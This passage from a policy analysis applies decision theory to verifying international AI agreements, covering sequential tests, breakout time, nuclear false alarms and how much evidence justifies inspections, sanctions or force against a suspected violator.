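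Some cases would take much longer than average, however, and Wald's test has no deadline. Its boundaries also depend only on the chosen error rates, not on the prior or the costs. With a prior of 5 percent, a ratio of 18 gives a posterior of 49 percent, so A would still be collecting evidence long after the posterior passed 20 percent. That is sensible only if A has time to spare.

### Violations that begin later

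Wald's test assumes that B has been cheating throughout or not at all, but B might comply for years and then start cheating. If B passed five of A's tests before it began to cheat, the product of the ratios would fall to about 0.0005. If A kept testing, it would then need six alarms in a row to lift the product above 18. The five clean results would count in B's favour even though B was not yet cheating when A ran those tests.

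Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to factory quality control, where a machine that has worked well for months can suddenly go wrong. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a remedy called CuSum, short for "cumulative sum". In effect, it multiplies the ratios as Wald did but resets the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a good record cannot hide a later change. With a boundary of 18, two alarms in a row are always enough for A to act.

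The drawback is that even an honest state will eventually cross the boundary by chance. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the trade-off. A rule designed for speed tends to be "trigger-happy", while one that tries too hard to avoid false alarms detects real changes late. If A ran its test every month, two possible rules would compare as follows:

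| Rule | Average time to a false alarm if B stays honest | Average delay once B starts cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any single alarm | 10 months | 1.3 months |
| CuSum with a boundary of 18 | 8.6 years | 2.8 months |

The second rule takes about six weeks longer to catch a cheat but produces a tenth as many false alarms. The longer wait is worthwhile if B needs eight months to finish its training run, but not if B needs only two.

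At sites where inspectors can measure power use, the delay might be only hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether power readings would reveal training that an operator was trying to conceal. The researchers divided day-long traces of power use into five-minute windows and counted the windows that looked like training. A simple rule based on that count flagged 68 percent of the training runs within an hour, 95 percent within three hours and all of them within six. With months of breakout time left, A would have no reason to act on the first hour's readings. But the method requires power data that B would not supply for a secret building. Some permitted work also resembles training closely enough to trigger the detector, and watching for longer would not prevent those false alarms.

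### Boundaries that close in

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, add a deadline to Wald's problem. They prove that the best stopping boundaries, expressed as posterior probabilities, move towards each other as the deadline approaches and finally meet. An observer should stop early only if the evidence is strong, because more is coming, but at the last moment has to choose whichever option looks better, even if the evidence is weak.

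In their model the two errors are equally bad, so the boundaries meet at 50 percent. A's boundaries would meet at 20 percent, its action probability. Suppose A can repeat its test for free, the results are independent, and sanctions work equally well at any time before the deadline:

| Tests A can still complete before the deadline | Drop the case below | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05% | 96% |
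| 2 | 0.4% | 84% |
| 1 | 3% | 53% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

With three tests left, A should impose sanctions at once only if it is at least 96 percent sure of a violation. If it is less sure, three clean results would bring its estimate below 20 percent, so waiting might save it from a mistake. A should therefore use an action probability of 20 percent only at its last chance to act, as long as it loses nothing by waiting for more evidence.

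Frazier and Yu's result depends on two conditions that might not hold for AI. Missing the deadline must be at least half as bad as deciding wrongly, since otherwise the observer might prefer to let the deadline pass. The deadline must also become more likely to arrive soon the longer it has not arrived. But A might believe that a research breakthrough will either come this year and put the banned capability within B's reach, or not come for a decade. If the year passed without a breakthrough, A could reasonably go back to demanding stronger evidence.

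### What a delay costs

Sanctions usually lose some of their value if A delays, because B's training run gets closer to completion. Let s be the share of the sanctions' benefit that remains if A waits for one more test. F is still 20 and M is still 80.

As before, acting at once costs (1 − p) × 20 on average, where p is the posterior. If A waits and B is innocent, there is a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, which costs 2 on average. If A waits and B is guilty, there is an 80 percent chance that the test will catch B, and late sanctions will then save 80s of the 80 at stake. The average loss is therefore 80 − 64s. Acting at once is cheaper when

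(1 − p) × 20 < (1 − p) × 2 + p × (80 − 64s)

which simplifies to

p > 18 / (98 − 64s)

Below a lower boundary of 1/(1 + 32s), even an alarm would not justify sanctions, so A has no reason to wait for the test.

| Share of the benefit left after waiting | Drop the case below | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 53% |
| 75% | 4% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 27% |
| 25% | 11% | 22% |
| 12.5% | 20% | 20% |

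The two boundaries meet when an eighth of the benefit remains. If less than that would remain, the test cannot help A, so A should decide immediately using the original 20 percent rule.

At a posterior of 17 percent, B's case lies between the boundaries in every row except the last. If waiting would lose half the benefit, A's expected loss is 10 from waiting, 13.9 from dropping the case, and 16.5 from imposing sanctions immediately. If the missing chips are an independent clue and raise the posterior to 30 percent, A should still wait when the delay would lose a quarter of the benefit, but act at once when it would lose half.

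With the same figures and a prior of 5 percent, A needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21 to act without waiting if waiting would lose none of the benefit of acting. The required ratio falls to 7 if waiting would lose half the benefit and to 4.75 if it would lose all of it.

### A deadline nobody knows

A does not know when B will finish, so it cannot be sure how much of the benefit will remain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that sanctions work fully until a deadline and do nothing afterwards. The share s is then the probability that the test result arrives in time. The table shows the posterior above which A should act at once if it knows that the deadline is four months away, and if it thinks two, four and six months equally likely:

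| Time the test takes | Deadline known to be 4 months away | Deadline equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 53% | 53% |
| 3 months | 53% | 33% |
| 5 months | 20% | 23% |

The average deadline is four months in both columns. But for a three-month test, uncertainty about the deadline lowers the figure from 53 to 33 percent, because the result now has a one-in-three chance of coming too late. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, the boundaries similarly close in earlier when the observer is less certain about the deadline.

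The five-month test is an exception. If A knew that the deadline was four months away, it would have no reason to wait for the result. But the deadline might be six months away, so the test could still be useful, and A should be slightly slower to act. Uncertainty about the deadline is therefore a reason to act sooner only when A would otherwise expect to have enough time for a test.

It makes no difference to the one-month test, which would finish before even the earliest deadline. A less accurate test that takes days could therefore be worth more to A than an excellent one that takes most of the remaining time. Frazier and Yu's observer also sees the deadline pass, whereas A might impose sanctions months after B has secretly finished.

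### How long a violator would need

Estimates of breakout time for AI vary widely, partly because they depend on what B already has. The eight months in the running example assume that B already has 10,000 chips and somewhere to run them. If B also had to build a data centre, it would need longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. Building the site and then training the model could therefore take B 12 to 20 months.

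But B might already have a hidden site. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but investigators could not completely rule one out if its owner was actively concealing it. With that many chips, B would finish in 25 days.

Better software would shorten these times. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes eight months today would take less than three months in a year's time and about four weeks in two years' time. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing required about sevenfold by itself.

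Permitted models could speed up forbidden research, since AI helps researchers write code and run experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause, includes this effect. Its scale runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. At full speed, going from the bottom to the top takes 18 months, but the second half takes only about three. Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, an agreement that permits models halfway up the scale leaves far less than half the breakout time.

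Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan considers two rival countries that both stop developing more capable AI when one is six months behind, close to the seven-month American lead over China that Finke cites. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumes a year later, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The time shrinks, even though the capability gap stays the same, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Monitoring that takes ten months to find a violation would be just fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Freezing the number of chips would remove this cause, but software would still improve.

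One proposal, which appeared online shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, would make breakout time the basis of the agreement. It was modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the proposal called for a minimum of two to three years, mainly because estimates are so uncertain. If negotiators aim for three years and are badly wrong, they may still have one year to respond, whereas if they aim for one year, they may have only four months. To meet the target, the proposal suggested destroying some of the most capable existing models, because it estimated that AI capable of improving itself without human help was only one to two years away.

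Scher and colleagues similarly acknowledge that existing chips might make breakout time too short. If governments decommissioned those chips and the factories and suppliers that produce them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The researchers still prefer to keep the chips under monitoring so that people can go on using current AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. That choice makes the agreement depend more on fast tests, since a slow investigation might end after the violator had finished.

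### False alarms of nuclear attack

If breakout time could be a few weeks, governments may conclude that they have to act on weak evidence. Cold War officers faced a much shorter deadline, since a Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, or perhaps ten minutes if fired from a submarine near the coast.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and dismissed the warning within minutes, although fighter aircraft had already taken off. On 3 June 1980, the screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 220. The numbers kept changing, and the sensors again showed nothing. Bomber crews had started their engines by the time officers dismissed the alarm. A faulty computer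 chip had caused it, and the same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

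The deadline in these cases was extremely short, but launching would have been a terrible decision. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack in any year was 1 in 1,000, and the warning system was certain to detect an attack but also produced one serious false alarm a year. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. Launching would make sense only if failing to launch during a real attack were about 1,000 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

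A shorter deadline can lower the probability of a violation that a state should require before acting, but not below the action probability. The action probability is 20 percent for A's sanctions, but it was far higher for a nuclear launch, so no deadline could have made weak evidence sufficient for a launch.

Both countries could also risk waiting, because they had submarines at sea that could retaliate even after an attack had destroyed other forces. In the earlier formula, s was close to 1 for the ability to retaliate. It was much lower for missiles in fixed silos, which an attack might destroy before anyone launched them. The pressure to act on weak evidence was strongest for the forces least likely to survive, which is partly why both countries prepared to launch on warning.

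These episodes are limited as evidence. They were all false alarms, so they show only the benefit of waiting, not the harm it would have done in a real attack. In his own account, Petrov stressed the small number of missiles and his distrust of the equipment, so surviving forces may have had little to do with his decision. Still, the officers let fighters take off and bombers start their engines on evidence far too weak to justify a launch, because they could reverse those steps.

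For an AI agreement, the equivalent of a submarine at sea would be a response that still works after a late discovery, which might be a leading country restarting its own AI programme. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and overtakes a leader that waits until the end, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first once it restarts. The leader can wait safely if that final position is all that matters, but not if the follower could do decisive harm during its temporary lead. Restarting is also no remedy if the danger is that nobody can control the resulting AI.

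Finke also describes earlier proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. That could keep a response useful until late in a training run, but only if the run used chips that required such keys.

### Buying time for better evidence

Negotiators can also lengthen breakout time. If A's first usable evidence takes five months to arrive and sanctions take three, an eight-month training run leaves A almost no time to investigate. A limit of 5,000 chips would lengthen the run to about 16 months and leave A eight months to run a three-month test.

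The extra time would allow A to harm fewer honest states and catch more violators. Suppose A starts with the suspicion scores from its existing monitoring (a d′ of 2 and a prior of 5 percent) and uses the further test only for cases between the two boundaries:

| Time for the further test | Test scores between | Act at once above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
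| None | No test | 1.78 | 59% | 3.8% | 2.4 |
| Enough, but waiting loses half the benefit | 1.09 and 1.98 | 1.98 | 76% | 3.5% | 2.1 |
| Enough, and waiting costs nothing | 0.74 and 2.53 | 2.53 | 78% | 2.8% | 1.4 |

In the second row, a third of the hits come late, so the average cost falls only a little. In the third row, A needs much stronger evidence to act without a test, yet it catches 78 percent of violators instead of 59. The improvement comes from the test's information, which A can use only if the agreement leaves enough time.

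A limit on chips would leave honest countries with fewer chips for permitted uses such as medicine and business software. It would also become less effective over time. If the computing needed for the banned model fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 5,000 chips would give 16 months of breakout time at first, about five and a half months after one year, and less than two months after two years. To keep breakout time at 16 months, the agreement would have to cut the limit to about 1,700 chips after one year and 560 after two, unless it also slowed research into more efficient training.

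The parties could instead agree to revise the evidence standard as breakout time changes. Gan similarly suggests either a response standard that depends on the date or an earlier end to the pause. In the running example, A would at first require a posterior of 53 percent before acting without a further test, and that threshold would fall towards 20 percent as the time for testing ran out. Honest states would then face a growing risk of wrongful sanctions, which would give them a reason to accept a lower limit on chips or faster inspections.

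## A separate threshold for each response

State A's satellite images left it about 17 percent sure that B was cheating, which is not enough to justify sanctions. But A could also ask B what the building is for, ask to send inspectors, or bomb it. If B is not cheating, a question would cause some embarrassment but an air strike could start a war, so A should require more evidence for the strike.

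The action probability, F / (F + M), depends on the response because F is the harm done by using that response against an innocent state. M varies too, since some responses would do more than others to stop a guilty B. A single standard of proof would therefore suit one response and be wrong for the rest. If A had to be 80 percent sure before doing anything, even sending inspectors, it could act in only 12 percent of violations with its current monitoring. If 5 percent were enough for any response, A could bomb B based on its prior alone.

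Doctors also require more evidence for some treatments than for others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung, doctors want to be almost certain that the spot is cancer, because the treatment is so toxic.

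Drafters of an AI agreement could easily lose this distinction in the wording. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow inspections of suspected sites on "credible information" and military action on "credible evidence", and a government could read those phrases as the same standard. Oddly, the procedure is stricter for inspections than for military action. An inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Military action needs no vote, so one state could act alone, and the council would review the action afterwards. The draft does call force a last resort and expects states to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. This sets an order for the responses but doesn't specify how much more certain a state should be before each one.

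### Testing before treating

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the thresholds for a doctor who can treat a patient, send the patient home, or order a test first. If the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where its result can change what the doctor does.

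If the test is free and harmless, both thresholds follow from the odds at which treatment becomes worthwhile, F/M:

odds at the testing threshold = (F / M) / likelihood ratio of a positive result

odds at the test-treatment threshold = (F / M) / likelihood ratio of a negative result

For A's sanctions and the further test of B's building, these formulas give boundaries of 3 and 53 percent, the same as when A lost nothing by waiting for the test.

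A study of tuberculosis shows how far these thresholds can move. South African doctors considered invented patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis, and said whether they would treat, test or do neither. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, report the resulting thresholds for hospital patients whose possible infection was outside the brain:

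| Patient's condition | Treat above, if no test is available | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 79.6% | 8.2% | 97% |
| Unstable | 3.4% | 0.08% | 23% |

The disease and the drugs are the same in both rows, but all three thresholds are lower for the unstable patient because a missed infection might soon be fatal. Urgency lowers the thresholds because the drugs can still help. A state's slower responses may no longer help by the time it decides to use them, and urgency then affects their thresholds differently.

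De Rooij and colleagues add that an expensive or harmful test may not be worth doing, even between the thresholds. This matters most just above the testing threshold, where the test's benefit is small. A data centre inspection is such a test, because it disrupts the site and may expose commercial or military secrets. A also has more than one possible "treatment". *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* explores this case for doctors.

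### From a question to an air strike

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe options for a state whose findings are inconclusive, but do not say how much evidence any of them requires.

The mildest response is a request for clarification. The nearest thing that exists for AI is the channel for AI-related incidents described in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), but it is meant for each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, not to ask about suspected violations. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it is unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Scher and colleagues propose that a state should acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with the ten days allowed for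 an answer under the treaty banning chemical weapons.

The second option is a focused investigation, in which inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site. They might interview more of its staff or check a larger sample of its work. The third is more intrusive verification, which gives inspectors access they would not normally have. In the extreme case they would read B's code themselves. If B is innocent and its secrets leak, nobody can undo the damage, so this option can be serious even though it may sound mild beside sanctions.

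The fourth option is a precautionary pause, in which B turns off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. The cost depends on how many chips B turns off. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in a separate calculation, turning off 10,000 chips for two weeks would waste about $7 million of computing. Turning off two million, roughly China's total by Epoch AI's estimate, would waste about $1.3 billion, and the customers who relied on those chips would lose more. A pause also gives A no proof about chips it does not know about.

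The last of the five is a partial penalty, in which A imposes part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability. This does not necessarily lower the action probability. If half a suspension of chip exports does half as much good against a guilty B and half as much harm to an innocent one, F and M both halve and the action probability stays at 20 percent. Above 20 percent the full suspension would be better, and below it A should do nothing. A partial penalty is the best choice only if the first part of the penalty does more good relative to its harm than the rest. Baker and colleagues have a different purpose for partial penalties, which is to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

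Sanctions and force are the obvious additions to the list. The entries below are rough judgements, and each would vary with the circumstances:

| Response | Cost if B is innocent | Can A reverse it? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Very low | Yes | Days |
| Focused investigation | Low: staff time and disruption | Mostly | Days to weeks |
| More intrusive verification | Moderate: secrets may leak | Not after a leak | Days to weeks |
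| Precautionary pause | Low for one site, high for a whole country | Yes, apart from the lost computing time | Hours, if B cooperates |
| Partial penalty | Part of the full penalty's cost | As for the full penalty | As for the full penalty |
| Sanctions | High | Mostly | Often months |
| Force | Very high: deaths, retaliation, perhaps war | No | Hours or days, if forces are ready |

A state could also respond by abandoning the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes devices that would enforce rules on AI chips, says that states would probably respond to a violation partly by ceasing to comply themselves, and that this would leave everyone in more danger. If B was innocent, A has destroyed a working agreement by mistake. A false alarm may therefore do more harm here than it would with sanctions, even though abandoning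 the agreement might look restrained because A does nothing directly to B.

### Why reversible steps need less evidence

A state that can undo a response can limit the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that suspending chip exports to an innocent B for a year costs 20, of which 16 builds up evenly over the year and 4 is lasting damage, such as customers who switch to other suppliers for good. If A would discover its mistake and lift the suspension after three months, the cost would be 4 for those months plus 4 in lasting damage, or 8. The action probability would fall from 20 percent to 8/88, or about 9 percent. A guilty B gains nothing from this, because A would not lift the suspension.

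Governments can turn chip exports off and on. The Trump administration halted sales of some AI chips to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of one licensed family of chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then said it was no longer shipping them. The company gave no reason, and the American government had permitted the sales, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The halt was therefore not a penalty for cheating, but it shows a weakness of suspension as a response, because a government cannot threaten to cut off a trade that has already stopped.

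Sanctions can also be lifted after much longer periods. Scher and colleagues note that most United Nations sanctions on Iran ended after it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. But Iran had changed its behaviour. To correct a false alarm, A would have to admit that there had been no violation, and governments find that hard, as the slow American retreat over the Kara Sea tremor suggests. If A had only an even chance of recognising its mistake after three months, and otherwise kept the suspension for the full year, the average cost would be 14 and the action probability 15 percent.

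A could improve those chances by giving each suspension an end date, so that officials would have to make the case again to renew it. The next example leaves out any such benefit and keeps the loss from a mistaken suspension at 20.

### Choosing between three responses

Suppose A could respond to B's building with an inspection, a suspension of chip exports, or an attack. Each response has its own M and F, again measured against doing nothing.

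The suspension keeps the earlier figures for sanctions, a benefit of 80 and a cost of 20. An attack would stop a guilty B more reliably, so its benefit is 95, but its cost is 400 if B is innocent. The inspection has a benefit of 19 and a cost of 1. The 19 assumes that inspectors have a 47.5 percent chance of finding a secret training run, and that a suspension imposed afterwards would still save A half of the 80 (0.475 × 40 = 19). The 1 covers disruption and the small chance that inspectors wrongly report a violation.

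| Response | Benefit if B is guilty (M) | Cost if B is innocent (F) | Action probability on its own | Best of the three when the posterior is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 19 | 1 | 5% | 5% to 24% |
| Suspension of chip exports | 80 | 20 | 20% | 24% to 96% |
| Attack | 95 | 400 | 81% | Above 96% |

The fourth column compares each response with doing nothing. The last column compares it with the other responses as well, and two of the three thresholds rise. To see why, take a posterior of p and work out A's average gain from each response, p × M − (1 − p) × F:

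| Posterior | Inspection | Suspension | Attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 | −17 | −385 | Do nothing |
| 17% | 2.4 | −3 | −316 | Inspection |
| 22% | 3.4 | 2 | −291 | Inspection |
| 30% | 5 | 10 | −252 | Suspension |
| 90% | 17 | 70 | 46 | Suspension |
| 98% | 18.6 | 78 | 85 | Attack |

If there is a 22 percent chance that B is guilty, a suspension is better than doing nothing, but an inspection is better still. At 90 percent, an attack would be worthwhile if A had no alternative, but a suspension achieves nearly as much against a guilty B and does far less harm to an innocent one.

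A more severe response has to justify what it adds to the next milder one. The formula for the action probability still works if A uses the extra cost and the extra benefit:

p > extra cost if innocent / (extra cost if innocent + extra benefit if guilty)

Moving from inspection to suspension adds 19 to the cost and 61 to the benefit, so the threshold is 19/80, or 24 percent. Moving from suspension to attack adds 380 to the cost but only 15 to the benefit, so the threshold is 380/395, or 96 percent. The attack's threshold is high mainly because suspension already works well. If A could not suspend exports, perhaps because B made its own chips, A would compare an attack with an inspection instead, and the threshold would fall to 84 percent.

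Unlike the sanctions-only rule, the example gives A a practical response to B's building. At a 17 percent probability of a violation, A should ask for an inspection. If the missing chips are an independent clue and raise the probability to 30 percent, A should suspend exports. Inspection is the recommended response between 5 and 24 percent, and these limits correspond to Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, with inspection as the test and suspension as the treatment.

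### When little time is left

Now suppose that A learns about the building much later, when B's training run is nearly complete. Inspectors would finish too late for A to use their findings, so the benefit of an inspection falls to zero. A suspension would also come mostly too late, so its benefit falls from 80 to 10. An attack would still work. Acting against an innocent B would do as much harm as before.

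| Response | Benefit if B is guilty (M) | Cost if B is innocent (F) | Action probability on its own | Best of the three when the posterior is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 0 | 1 | None | Never |
| Suspension of chip exports | 10 | 20 | 67% | 67% to 82% |
| Attack | 95 | 400 | 81% | Above 82% |

A now needs to be 67 percent sure before it suspends exports, up from 24 percent when it had time. The threshold for an attack falls from 96 percent to 82 percent. With a prior of 5 percent, the likelihood ratio needed for a suspension rises from about 6 to 38, and the ratio needed for an attack falls from about 480 to 85. An approaching deadline therefore raises the threshold for slow measures and lowers it for fast, severe ones.

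The earlier finding that A should suspend exports on weaker evidence as the deadline approaches assumed that a suspension would still work if A imposed it at once, and that only further delay would reduce its value. The threshold falls only until the last date on which a suspension can take full effect. It then rises, because A would lose just as much from a suspension that achieves less and less. If sanctions take three months to work, the threshold starts to rise three months before B finishes.

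The threshold for an attack falls only because the alternative has become worse. It cannot fall below 81 percent, because below that point doing nothing is better than attacking. Even so, the lower threshold would lead A to attack many more innocent states. Suppose A applied these rules to 100,000 cases using its current monitoring, and 5 percent of the states were cheating. It would attack about 2 innocent states if it had plenty of time and about 61 if it had little. The exact numbers depend on the far tails of the bell curves, but any lower threshold would mean more attacks on innocent states.

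Between 5 and 67 percent, A now has no response worth taking, although it had good options across that whole range when there was time. Even at 50 percent, a suspension would bring A an average loss of 5, and an attack an average loss of 152. The lack of alternatives does not make an attack worthwhile, but it might tempt officials to launch one. A may find it very hard to do nothing when it sees an even chance that B is about to acquire a dangerous AI model.

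A fast, reversible response would help more than a lower standard of proof. Suppose B turned off the chips in the suspected building within hours and kept them off until inspectors had finished. The training run could not advance in the meantime, so the inspection would be useful again. If shutdown and inspection together had a benefit of 60 and a cost of 4, A should use them once the posterior reaches about 6 percent, and the threshold for an attack would rise from 82 percent to 92 percent.

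It may be hard to get a guilty B to turn the chips off. Scher and colleagues would require states to power down declared chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and their draft allows for chips that the council could disable remotely. Neither measure would work on smuggled chips in a secret building. A would need B's cooperation to shut those down, although a refusal would itself be evidence of a violation if honest states usually cooperated.

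### Warnings, momentum and unknown costs

The example treats each response as a separate choice with known consequences. In practice, an early step can change what happens later.

If A asks a question or requests an inspection, B learns that A is suspicious and might delete records, move the model elsewhere, or hurry to finish. Suppose this warning cut the inspectors' chance of finding the training run from 47.5 to 10 percent. The benefit of the inspection would fall from 19 to 4, while its downside stayed at 1. That 4 to 1 ratio is the same as the suspension's 80 to 20, so an inspection would be worthwhile only above 20 percent. Since a suspension would achieve more in that range, A would never have a reason to inspect.

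Scher and colleagues try to limit this problem by requiring access within 24 hours of the council's decision. During that time, other states could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. These checks could stop B from removing a lorry full of chips but not from wiping a disk. The draft also gives the suspect five days to answer a first request for clarification, which would be plenty of warning if A followed the steps in order. If A fears that B will destroy evidence, it may do better to skip this request and ask for an inspection directly. A warning can also be useful, since a guilty B might abandon the training run rather than risk discovery, and A would then have achieved its aim without proving anything.

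Mild steps can also create pressure to escalate. Once A's leaders have publicly demanded an inspection, an inconclusive result may make them look weak unless they go further. Suppose each inspection has a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack that A would not otherwise have made. If B is innocent, this adds 4 (1 percent of 400) to the expected harm of the inspection, bringing it to 5. If B is guilty, it adds about 1 to the benefit. The inspection's action probability then rises from 5 percent to 20 percent. If a suspension carries the same risk, inspection is the best choice only between 20 and 24 percent, so at 17 percent A should leave B's building alone.

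It is hard to judge from history how strong this pressure would be. Scher and colleagues cite the inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which ended in an American and British bombing campaign in 1998. But Iraq had obstructed the inspectors, so the inspections alone did not cause the bombing. The long American dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar never led to force, and international inspectors regularly visit nuclear plants without causing a crisis. The risk is probably greatest when an inspection is rare, public and aimed at a rival. Making inspections routine would reduce the risk, as would committing before the visit to close the case if inspectors find nothing.

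The costs of escalation are the weakest numbers in the example. Nobody knows what attacking an innocent state's data centre would cost, and 400 could be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Cost of attacking an innocent B | Attack threshold with plenty of time | Attack threshold with little time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 51% |
| 400 | 96% | 82% |
| 4,000 | 99.6% | 98% |

De Rooij and colleagues point out that doctors have trouble estimating rare harms, such as deaths caused by a treatment. For A, the rare harm is a major war, which would be so destructive that a small error in its probability would change the whole calculation. The risk of war also reduces the benefit of attacking a guilty B, which could retaliate too. Suppose a war would be a loss of 10,000, and an attack on a guilty B has a 1 percent chance of starting one that the original figures left out. That risk is an average loss of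 100, which turns the benefit of 95 into a loss of 5. A should then not attack even if it is certain that B is cheating.

*The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that stopping AI development might require military force in extreme cases, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using it. But it argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible for sanctions, or for force against a weak state. But even a very worried leader could reasonably conclude that attacking a nuclear power would make matters worse, and more evidence of cheating would not change that.

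Officials may also give the two kinds of error different moral weights. De Rooij and colleagues report that doctors typically say they would treat suspected tuberculosis only if its probability were above 20 to 50 percent. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around 2 to 3 percent. One possible reason for the gap is that doctors feel worse about a death they cause than about one they fail to prevent. A leader might likewise feel worse about bombing an innocent country than about failing to stop a violation. Counting that feeling in F would raise the threshold for an attack much more than the threshold for asking a question.

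Finally, the harm from a mistake may depend on the evidence. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes medical decisions in which the value of each outcome depends on the probability of disease from those in which it doesn't. An accusation between states is probably more like the first kind. Other governments would forgive a mistaken suspension more readily if the evidence had looked strong, so the same mistake would harm A less at a posterior of 60 percent than at 25. A single estimate of F, averaged over all cases, would then make A slightly too willing to suspend exports on weak evidence. A should therefore estimate F for a case close to the threshold, where F affects the decision most.

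## How cheats and honest parties adapt to the threshold

The chance that B is cheating depends partly on how much evidence State A demands, because B will probably consider how A would judge it before deciding whether to cheat. A's estimate of that chance has so far ignored this. If A demands near-certainty, cheating is fairly safe, and a prior of 5 percent may be too low. If A acts on slight evidence, cheating is dangerous, but honesty is risky too, because A will sometimes punish honest states.

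### A game without evidence

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which one side has promised to obey a rule that it might gain by breaking, and the other side has to decide how to deal with possible violations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces such models to work on arms control in the 1960s.

In the simplest version A has no evidence at all. It chooses whether to impose sanctions, B chooses whether to cheat, and neither knows what the other has chosen. A's costs are still F = 20 and M = 80. B's payoffs, also invented, are as follows:

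| | A acts | A waits |
|---|---|---|
| B cheats | −30 | +10 |
| B is honest | −15 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If B always cheated, A would always act. B would then do better to be honest, getting −15 instead of −30, so A would stop acting and B would go back to cheating. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to prefer either of its choices.

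Suppose A acts with probability a. B then gets 10 − 40a on average from cheating and −15a from honesty. These are equal when a = 10/25, so A acts 40 percent of the time. B cheats 20 percent of the time, because that is A's threshold, the probability of cheating at which acting and not acting are equally good for A.

Now suppose A's loss from a false alarm doubles to 40, perhaps because sanctions would now hurt A's own exporters more. The probability of cheating above which A prefers to act rises to 40/120, so B cheats 33 percent of the time instead of 20, while A still acts 40 percent of the time.

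Doubling A's loss from a mistake does not change how often A acts. If B went on cheating 20 percent of the time, A would stop acting. B could then cheat without risk, so it would cheat more, until at 33 percent A was willing to act again. A acts just often enough to leave B indifferent between cheating and complying, so the rate at which A acts depends only on B's payoffs. A harsher penalty therefore makes A act less often but does not reduce cheating. If B's payoff when A catches it cheating fell from −30 to −60, A would act only 18 percent of the time, and B would still cheat 20 percent of the time.

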